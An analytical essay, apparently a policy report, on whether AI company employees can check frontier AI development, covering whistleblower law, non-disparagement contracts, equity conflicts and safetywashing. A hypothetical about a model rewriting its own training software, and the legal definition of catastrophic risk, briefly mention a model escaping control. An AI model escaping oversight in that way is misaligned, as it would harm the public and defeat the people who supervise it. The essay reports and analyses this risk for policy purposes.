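The midterm elections may have mattered more. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These voters were not necessarily worried about losing control of AI, because data centres are also unpopular for other reasons.

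By 1 December a few proposals had made progress. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, was reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, to require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The July signatories had described the same danger, though she could equally have learned of it from the companies' own announcements. Gallego's special committee had met opposition from some incoming committee chairs, who wanted to keep AI policy within their own committees.

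Congress might also question employees directly. Greg Casar, another Democratic representative, said after the November report that "the American people deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. From January, his party's committee chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify. Sworn testimony from named people who saw the tests would be much better evidence than anonymous quotations, and lawmakers could ask the companies for the underlying results.

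Earlier testimony gives only modest grounds for hope. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, warned a Senate subcommittee about advanced AI in September 2024, and Congress passed no law in response. After Frances Haugen testified about Facebook in 2021, senators wrote a children's online safety bill. The Senate passed it almost three years after her testimony, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

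### Can employees change what their company lobbies for?

Leading the Future is a political group that raises money from people in the AI industry to oppose candidates who want strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. By the end of September, Greg Brockman had cancelled a further $25 million donation to the group, after some OpenAI researchers openly criticised it.

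This was a clear but small concession. Brockman could withdraw his own donation without changing any OpenAI policy, and the election was only five weeks away. He may also have had reasons unrelated to his colleagues, since many voters were angry about AI and money from a well-known AI executive could have embarrassed the candidates he hoped to help. Still, the researchers had criticised a specific payment and it did not happen, so the result matched the complaint more closely than it did with the July letter.

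OpenAI's support for state regulation is more important and harder to explain. Employees credit their own pressure, OpenAI credits what it has seen in its technology, and others who spoke to Curi point to the political backlash. These explanations are hard to separate because the models became more dangerous, the staff more outspoken and the public angrier at the same time, in the summer and autumn of 2026.

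OpenAI backed California's bill on independent audits only at the last moment, which weakly suggests that it was giving way to pressure. If its own test results had convinced it that AI companies needed outside auditors, it would have had good reason to say so earlier, while legislators were still writing the bill. But we can't tell from the timing whether any pressure came from staff or from voters, and a long internal argument could also have caused the delay.

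OpenAI's explanation also suggests that its employees had more influence than it might seem. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, executives may have changed course because of what researchers found in their ordinary work.

A company can ask for a law and still propose a weak one, which is Rob Wiblin's complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill. Employees who want strong rules would therefore need to follow the drafting closely, which takes more time than signing a letter and usually attracts less attention.

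### Should safety researchers publicly oppose superintelligence?

The July signatories avoided a question that safety researchers had argued about online in 2025. Some campaigners wanted researchers at AI companies to say publicly, if they believed it, that nobody should be building superintelligence. They worried that an official who heard company researchers calmly discussing technical progress, and nothing more, might conclude that the people who know most aren't frightened. Saying that AI carries risks does little to correct this, because people in many industries say that about their products. A researcher who asked the government to stop every company, including their own employer, would be much harder to misunderstand.

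Some company researchers agreed with the campaigners. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI reckless and thought a decades-long global halt would probably be an improvement. The researcher stayed because it seemed valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence. Others disagreed with the policy itself. An OpenAI employee opposed a general ban because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up, making a sudden leap possible when the ban ended. The employee would have supported banning dangerous forms of superintelligence in advance.

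The most detailed objections came from a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who doubted that a ban was politically feasible or that governments would implement it well. The researcher thought employees who want to influence policy should support measures that are more likely to pass. The researcher also thought public statements would achieve little because safety staff disagreed. Even if half of them called for a halt, politicians would hear a confused argument among experts, much as they already did. The researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had been willing to call for one.

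Large companies also usually decide which employees may speak to journalists or appear on podcasts, and their communications staff may want to approve a recording before it goes out. A researcher who used an interview to call the industry reckless would probably not get permission for another, and might be fired for repeatedly giving such interviews against instructions. The Google DeepMind researcher considered this normal for a big company and thought it was reasonable to give up some frankness in exchange for influence inside the company. The researcher also thought audiences should know that employees speaking in public don't say everything they think.

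One campaigner found this much more troubling. Audiences often don't make that allowance, so they may hear a carefully cheerful interview and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. The campaigner thought a researcher should consider resigning and saying why if their company stopped them from mentioning in passing that the race was a mistake, when many eminent scientists were saying the same. But both sides thought a frank memo to colleagues might do more good than a public statement, at least from someone who wasn't well known.

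The events of 2026 support parts of each case. More than 1,200 people signed the July letter, but perhaps few of them would have signed a call to stop building superintelligence, so the prediction about 50 employees may still have been right. The claim that a few more voices would make no difference has held up less well. When a handful of Anthropic employees said in September that AI could kill everyone, dozens of members of Congress responded within days. They may have listened only because of the break-in, and Congress hasn't passed anything. But politicians treated warnings from current employees as news, even though famous scientists outside the companies had been saying similar things for years.

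### The atomic scientists of 1945–46

In his comment on the July letter, Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI with splitting the atom. Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb also tried to influence how their government used it, and the results of their efforts are known.

In June 1945 a committee at the University of Chicago, where part of the atomic bomb project was based, sent the War Department a secret report. The Nobel laureate James Franck chaired the committee, and the physicist Leo Szilard was a member. The committee argued that the US could not keep its lead for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer,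 replied that they could not think of a demonstration that was likely to end the war.

Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. An early draft asked him to rule out using the bomb at that stage of the war. Szilard softened it to attract more support, much as the 2026 letter was worded to do, and about 70 people signed the version of 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. The petition went through the army, which was slow to pass it on, and Truman probably never saw it. The US bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

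The scientists had more influence on policy once the bomb was no longer secret. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have set harsh penalties for breaching secrecy and let military officers hold the top posts in atomic energy. A House committee finished its hearings on the bill in one day, then reopened them after scientists protested. Scientists from the project sites formed a federation, came to Washington, spoke to the press and taught senators some nuclear physics. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, which put a commission of five civilians in charge of atomic energy.

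The scientists had help from Truman and some of his officials, who had also come to prefer civilian control and might have amended the first bill anyway. But the committee had meant to move quickly, and it reopened the hearings directly after the scientists objected. This suggests that their objections had an effect, and similar evidence is missing for the July letter. The result also lasted, as a civilian department still oversees the production of American nuclear weapons. However, the Act was a compromise that gave the military a formal advisory role and kept strict secrecy rules that many scientists disliked.

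The scientists failed to get international control of atomic energy, which the Franck committee had cared about most. The US proposed it in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. The signatories of the July letter are asking for something closer to international control than to civilian control, because pacing AI development also depends on rival governments trusting or checking each other.

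Today's employees resemble the atomic scientists of 1946 more than those of 1945 in that they can appeal to the public and to legislators who need help understanding the technology. But most of them work for companies with billions of dollars at stake, so legislators have more reason to question their motives. After the war, Congress was going to pass an atomic energy law because the government had to replace its wartime project, so the scientists only had to influence which law it passed. Today's employees lack that advantage because Congress can still choose not to pass an AI law.

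## What keeps employees from speaking freely?

Most employees of the leading AI companies didn't sign the July letter, and the people who described unreleased models to Axios in November would not give their names. Many of those who didn't sign presumably have no complaint. Others may have agreed by contract not to criticise their employer, doubt that the law would protect them, or own shares that would lose value if people believed their warning. Some may also have grown used to things that would have alarmed them before they joined.

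### What employees sign

A confidentiality duty forbids an employee to reveal the company's private information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism relies only on public information. If a former Google engineer, relying only on newspaper reports, said that Google shouldn't sell AI to armies, that would break a non-disparagement clause but not a confidentiality duty. If the engineer admiringly described an unpublished training method to a friend at Anthropic, that would break only the confidentiality duty.

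AI companies have a good reason to keep their methods confidential, since competitors would copy them. A ban on criticism is harder to justify because it protects the company's reputation rather than its secrets.

OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the agreement and reported on it in May 2024. Her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

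New employees could hardly have foreseen this. A commenter in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online discussion, explained that the employment contract had one line about it, which said that departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release". People normally take that to mean giving up the right to sue over their time at the company, but OpenAI's version added the lifetime ban on criticism.

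*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Within about a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the clause. Publicity seems to be the only plausible cause of such a quick reversal. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, but a threat can silence people even if the company never acts on it.

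An Anthropic co-founder said the same year that he would not deny that the company had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. He said anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

American labour law already placed some limits on non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. *NLRB Limits Employers' Use of Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions* (Funderburg, Sullivan and Torres, 2023) explains that the National Labor Relations Board, in its 2023 McLaren Macomb decision, held that such terms in severance agreements tend to interfere with employees' right to act together. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that, on the Board's reasoning, a company breaks the law merely by offering an agreement with these terms. But the right to act together mainly concerns working conditions, and most managers don't have it, so it would probably give little protection to a team leader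 who wanted to warn the public about AI.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

More than two years after OpenAI's reversal, some British employees of Google DeepMind still had contracts that barred them from ever criticising Google. Sofia Liguori, who had resigned as a research engineer in London over military work, told the BBC about the clause on 21 October 2026. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just left for similar reasons, posted the wording from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he said it had no exception for disclosures protected by whistleblowing law. Kirsch had complained formally in September, but nothing had changed.

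After hearing Liguori, current staff checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". One employee told The Washington Post, according to NDTV, that speaking out was often "the only way that people find out" about AI's harms. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later the company said it had recently dropped the post-employment ban from new recruits' contracts.

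The protest got this response within nine days, whereas Kirsch's private complaint had achieved nothing, so publicity again seems to have prompted Google to act. But the clause remains in existing contracts, and new recruits still may not disparage Google while they work there. Google's promise not to enforce the clause offers some protection, but the company could change its mind, as it did about weapons.

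One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and said its purpose must then be "to basically intimidate people". Google says it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety. Whatever Google intended, the clause could frighten people who didn't know whether a court would uphold it. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes Kirsch as saying that staff were "scared to speak out" because of their contracts.

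### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

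- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over AI risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
- It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
- It will support open criticism and let employees raise these concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
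- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, since an employee might be the one who decides that the other routes have failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Google's lifetime clause plainly conflicted with the first principle. But a company that adopts all four principles can later abandon them, so employees would also want legal protection.

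### Whom does the law protect?

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Staff responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents; all employees for breaches of law | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
| Existing US federal law | Government employees; company staff for particular kinds of wrongdoing | For company staff, mainly offences such as fraud on shareholders | Varies by law | Varies by law |
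| Proposed US federal law | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, failure to respond to a serious danger | Managers, federal officials, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| European Union | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | A company channel or public authority; the public in some cases | Each country decides, but the employer must justify a dismissal |
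| United Kingdom | Workers, including agency staff | Crimes, legal breaches, dangers to health and safety, and some other failures | The employer or listed official bodies; the press under stricter conditions | Tribunal claim, with no cap on compensation for dismissal |

California's law matters most for now because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, and forbids contracts that would stop them. It protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident (FindLaw). Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few who study catastrophic risks. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to look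 for dangers in new models. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping to make a weapon such as a biological one, by committing certain crimes without human oversight, or by escaping control. An employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face would have needed reason to think it could do that much harm. New York, by contrast, protects reports of significant danger to even one person.

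SB 53 makes it harder for a company to disguise retaliation as dismissal for another reason. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to FindLaw. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal. A burden of proof like SB 53's would help an employee in such a case, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk probably excludes concerns like hers.

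California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a dismissed employee could also win damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute leaves the remedies unclear and will lead to long, expensive lawsuits.

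Federal law protects only government employees when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, with no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend this standard to AI companies. He introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

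Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a bipartisan House draft also contains whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on the final wording, California employees could gain a federal right and lose some of their protections under SB 53.

Legal protection may not deter a company from retaliating if it is willing to risk a lawsuit. In July 2026, Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they helped the Senate investigate children's safety, according to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Nobody has proved the allegation, but employees elsewhere could easily hear of it and decide to stay quiet.

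### A lawful but dangerous training run

Suppose Halden, the imaginary company whose staff petitioned over a faulty model, now plans to let a new model rewrite its own training software for a month without anyone checking the changes. Assume no law specifically forbids this. Mara, an engineer who maintains Halden's computers, thinks the model has a one-in-twenty chance of escaping and doing enormous damage. Her manager tells her to drop the subject.

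If Mara works in San Francisco, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because assessing the model's dangers isn't her job. It would bar Halden from punishing a colleague on the risk team for warning the attorney general. But the attorney general has no clear power to stop a lawful training run, and SB 53 wouldn't protect Mara or her colleague if they went to a newspaper. Mara would have more options if Halden had promised outside review of such runs in its published safety plan and then skipped it. Breaking that plan could violate SB 53 for a company of Halden's size, and any employee may report a violation.

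Existing federal law would help Mara only if Halden had also done something like mislead its shareholders. Under Grassley's bill, she could tell federal officials that Halden had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger.

In Paris, Mara would need to point to a breach of EU law, but she might find one. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a careless assessment could be a breach even though nothing bans the run itself. She could report it to the authorities. She could also go public if the danger was imminent, or if the authorities took no appropriate action within the time allowed, generally three months. If Halden had assessed the risks properly and decided to go ahead, her case would be much weaker.

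In London, Mara could be protected for reporting a danger to anyone's health or safety even if no law had been broken, but she would have to reasonably believe that people were being endangered or were "likely" to be. In a case about a different kind of failure, a British appeal tribunal read "likely" in this statute to mean more probable than not. Halden's lawyers could argue that a one-in-twenty chance falls well short of that. Mara's lawyers could reply that exposing people to such a chance already endangers them. If she won that argument, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 would void any contract term that stopped her from making a protected disclosure, including a clause like Google's.

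### Which companies publish their whistleblowing policies?

Employees usually complain inside the company first, as did about three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme. But staff at most AI companies couldn't compare their employer's complaints procedure with anyone else's. In July 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing groups and academics asked the companies to publish their internal policies and figures on how well these worked. OpenAI was the only one of the six companies the campaign examined that had published its policy, and it did so after the criticism of its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were among those that had not, and none of the major companies published figures on results. One employee told the campaigners that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable.

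This count predates SB 53, which now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who complained and report to directors every quarter. The whistleblower section doesn't require them to publish the policy. Employees who report a danger in good faith but without what the law calls "reasonable cause" can use the internal channel, but if their names leak, SB 53 may not protect them from retaliation.

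### Shares and careers

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. An engineer who receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after two, would normally keep $2 million and forfeit the rest. OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual because it put the vested $2 million at risk. At most companies, she would lose only the unvested shares, but that still gives her a reason to stay quiet for two more years. If the company grants her new shares in the meantime, she may always have unvested shares to lose by leaving.

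An employee whose shares have vested can leave without forfeiting them, but she still has a financial interest in the company's reputation. If she owns $5 million in shares and her public warning lowers their price by 10%, she loses $500,000.

This conflict of interest is most serious for people who judge whether a model is safe. When Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in late 2025, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity in a job that involved evaluating the character of the company's model, Claude. The reader thought that people in such jobs should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums if they found further training unsafe. Similarly, auditors generally may not own shares in a company whose accounts they check. An AI company could pay its safety evaluators in cash instead, though matching what their colleagues get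 in shares would be expensive.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could make its employees more or less candid. Staff of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company allows it. After a listing, they often have to wait some months, but can then sell all their shares and speak with less to lose. But a listed company has to worry about its share price, and securities law restricts what employees may reveal about anything likely to affect the price. Its lawyers will probably want to approve more of what staff say.

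The listing also gives Anthropic's staff legal protection under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The act might therefore protect an employee who reported that Anthropic had seriously misled investors about the safety of its models. It is too early to know which of the listing's effects will matter more.

Someone who can afford to lose the shares may still want a career in AI. Few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who gets a reputation as a leaker may run out of places to apply. TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses* reports the former director's allegation that DeepMind's contracts in Britain can keep people from joining a competitor for up to a year. A researcher on the usual American visa for skilled workers generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another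 sponsor.

### Does the job change the person?

Contracts and shares can explain why employees hide their opinions. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks the job changes the opinions themselves. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells people who join a frontier company to influence it that they are deluded. She argues that one recruit can't steer a thousand-person company that has duties to its investors and is racing its competitors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

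Elmore says that in 2016 she favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because AI companies were still small enough for newcomers to shape their culture. She thinks this was no longer possible by the time ChatGPT appeared and the companies had a valuable product. She also worries about people who have never worked at an AI company but stay quiet because they hope to work at one or because they defer to friends who do.

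Employees also face social pressure from critics like her. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, when Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout". Someone in his position might reconsider after such a response, or might prefer the company of their new colleagues.

One reader of Elmore's essay, who took no position on whether people should quit, concluded more generally that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate their influence on others compared with others' influence on them. The reader added that the total influence people exert in a group must equal the total they receive. This is true by definition, but a few people can still exert most of it. At an AI company those few probably include the founders, and a new recruit has little reason to expect that much influence.

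Experiments support the claim about money. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. They paid participants for correctly guessing what a judge would award, but plaintiffs still guessed higher than defendants. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to agree on a settlement, compared with 6% of those who read the file first.

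Arguing for a position can also make people believe it. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. Speakers became more confident in the side they had to argue, and an hour of hearing both sides did not remove the effect, though the effect was smaller than in laboratory studies. AI employees have years to correct such a bias and can see test results that might embarrass them into dropping it, but they also have far more money at stake than the people in these studies.

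Research on workplaces is more mixed. *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), by Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal, describes an experiment in which 128 bank employees tossed coins in private and were offered money for each winning toss they reported. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported about 58% wins, against 52% for the others, so thinking about work seems to have made some of them cheat. A larger 2019 study of bankers in other countries did not find the effect.

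Companies also attract people who already fit. In *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at large American accounting firms. Auditors whose firms did more to socialise them ended up with values closer to the firm's, which supports Elmore. But those whose values matched the firm's at the start adjusted faster, and those who fitted badly were more likely to leave.

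Departures alone can make it look as if working at a company changed employees' views. Suppose 100 people join an AI company, and 50 of them think it is moving too fast. Then 30 of those 50 leave, along with 10 of the others. Of the 60 who remain, 20 think the company is moving too fast, so the share has fallen from half to a third even though nobody changed their mind.

Neither Elmore nor the readers who replied to her cited any measurement of this effect inside AI companies. To separate it from the effect of departures, researchers would have to ask recruits about AI risk before they started and again a year or two later. They would have to do the same with people who left or turned down an offer. An AI company could easily survey its recruits but would have little reason to publish an unflattering result.

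### Can employees guard against it?

The reader who restated Elmore's argument also suggested that employees announce before joining which company actions would make them leave, live well below their salary, and keep friends outside the company. The motorcycle experiment gives some support for setting conditions early, since people judged the file more evenly when they read it before they had a stake. But employees would do better to let someone else decide whether the company has broken the conditions, because they may not want to notice a breach.

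Giving shares away removes much of the personal gain. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. But someone who plans to give $10 million to charity still has a reason to want a high share price, and may find that reason easier to defend than greed. One reader told Elmore that quitting could reduce an employee's donations by $100,000 a year, and encouraged employees to give more instead. Elmore replied that employees could earn comparable salaries elsewhere.

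The job doesn't seem to corrupt everyone, since Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and some staff became more alarmed during 2026 while still employed. These cases don't show how many others the job has quietened, though. Someone with a large stake may also lose little by giving a warning, as when Anthropic's co-founders signed the July letter. Employees saying that their own company's next model was unsafe to release would be better evidence of independence, but those who said so in November did it anonymously.

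## Does taking part legitimise unchecked commercial development?

Some critics argue that an employee could resist all of these pressures and still do harm, because outsiders trust an AI company more when people like her work there. They call this legitimation: making an activity appear acceptable to the public, recruits or government, whether or not it has improved. Set out in steps, their argument is:

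1. Respected people who care about safety join AI companies or stay at them.
2. Their presence reassures recruits, the public and lawmakers.
3. People who feel reassured press less for outside control.
4. With less outside control, the company stays free to race its competitors.
5. So these people do harm by taking part, even when their own work is good.

Nobody disputes the first step. The second requires critics to show that people think better of a company because safety researchers work there. The third needs separate evidence, since someone can admire Anthropic's researchers and still want the government to inspect the company. The fourth holds only if outside control would otherwise have been imposed and would have slowed the company down.

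Even then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out the good the researchers do. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without a strong law and 6% with one, and that a safety team's reputation lowers the chance of such a law from 30% to 27%. The team's reputation then adds 0.12 percentage points to the risk. The team does more good than harm by staying if its technical work cuts the risk by more than that, but the critics are right if it cuts the risk by less. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

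### From ethics washing to safetywashing

Critics of the technology industry made a similar charge in the late 2010s, when many companies were publishing ethical principles and appointing advisory boards. They accused companies of ethics washing, which means using voluntary ethics measures to look responsible and delay binding rules.

In a 2019 newspaper article, "Ethics washing made in Europe", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described how taking part can legitimise unchecked commercial development. He had sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, which included only four ethicists. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but other members, many of them from industry, got the phrase removed. Metzinger wasn't proud of the resulting guidelines, yet he thought they were the best in the world on the subject. The guidelines didn't remove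 the pressure for a law, and the EU banned some uses of AI five years later.

Safetywashing is the charge that a company presents work as making AI safer when it does little to reduce the danger or mainly helps the product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on popular safety tests with their general ability, and found that more capable models scored better on many of the tests. A company could therefore mislead people about its progress on safety by building a more capable model and truthfully reporting its higher safety score.

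A safety team can legitimise a company even without safetywashing. If the team's work is honest and useful, outsiders have better reasons to trust the company, and may trust it too much.

Some safety researchers reply that a company has cheaper ways to earn goodwill than paying people to study human extinction, which much of the public finds a strange thing to worry about. This is probably true of goodwill among customers, but the argument is less convincing for machine-learning researchers who share the worry, because the companies badly want to hire them and ordinary advertising is unlikely to attract them.

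### Do safety teams help companies recruit?

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps AI companies lobby politicians, sell to consumers, and hire idealistic people to make their models more capable. Ellen also objects that safety researchers at these companies can't invent general safety methods as fast as their colleagues build larger models and connect them to more of the world, that the same methods can make a model a better product, and that managers can move a safety researcher to product work.

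Ellen complained in particular about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some were for prompt engineers or IT support staff, whose work has little to do with safety. Ellen asked the organisation to warn applicants, since many would click through without reading its longer articles on the drawbacks. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings.

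A member of its staff replied that Ellen was wrong about safety research, and that even jobs outside it at these companies could be the best career step for some readers. One reader then asked about a "halo effect", in which an organisation known for doing good passes some of its reputation to the employers it recommends. Another commenter accepted that this was a drawback but thought that having safety-minded people inside the companies mattered more, though neither offered a way to measure the effect.

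The most direct reply to Ellen was that the companies would develop AI anyway. On this view, if a worried researcher turned down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned would take it, and the safetywashing would continue, though slightly less effectively. This is a good argument for one person deciding alone, but Ellen wanted careers advisers and the wider community to withdraw their endorsement together. That could make many candidates hesitate at once, and it is less clear that the company could replace them all.

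There is some evidence that a good reputation helps employers hire. In field experiments on two online labour markets, Vanessa Burbano (2016) found that people asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility, and that the best performers gave up the most pay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain part of this, but the company was also growing fast and its shares were rising in value.

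If a company recruits people on its reputation for safety, those who joined for that reason will be the hardest to keep if it breaks its promises. That reputation can therefore give employees leverage as well as help the company race. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether employees use their leverage.

### Who bends the rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends public rules towards its own interests. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were seeking influence and how. The experts' main worries were no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others.

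| How companies gain influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

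Of these channels, status is the closest to legitimation, and it came up in fewer than half of the interviews. But the counts show how many experts thought of each channel, not how much influence it gives a company. Lobbying is also easier to notice than an official's admiration for a famous scientist. Employees can contribute to capture in more practical ways too, since a government that lacks its own experts will ask the companies' experts for help.

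Opponents of regulation make the reverse accusation. In 2025 David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting California's SB 53, saying that its warnings were exaggerated and would hurt startups. Amodei answered that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Critics have therefore accused Anthropic of seeking rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak. This doesn't show that it has struck the right balance, so we have to look at what a particular proposal would do.

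### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This gave people deciding whether to work there a strong reason to believe the company would behave differently from its competitors.

The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Anthropic said it would publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for improving safety, but would not necessarily stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while others carried on, which is the same argument as the reply to Ellen, applied to a company instead of a researcher.

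The change supports the critics' claim that the company remains free to race. In 2024, when Anthropic could point to its own voluntary promise, it also asked California's legislators to remove pre-catastrophe enforcement from SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The promise evidently did not reassure all of them, because they still passed an amended bill, which the governor vetoed.

Amodei defended the new policy in October, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the non-profits behind the July letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, prints the exchange. Calvin had listed the abandoned pledge among nine reasons to doubt the company. Amodei said Anthropic needed the flexibility, and described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for others by showing that responsible development is possible. He also listed steps that had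 cost Anthropic money. It had held back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June to improve their cyber safeguards, and it estimated that the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

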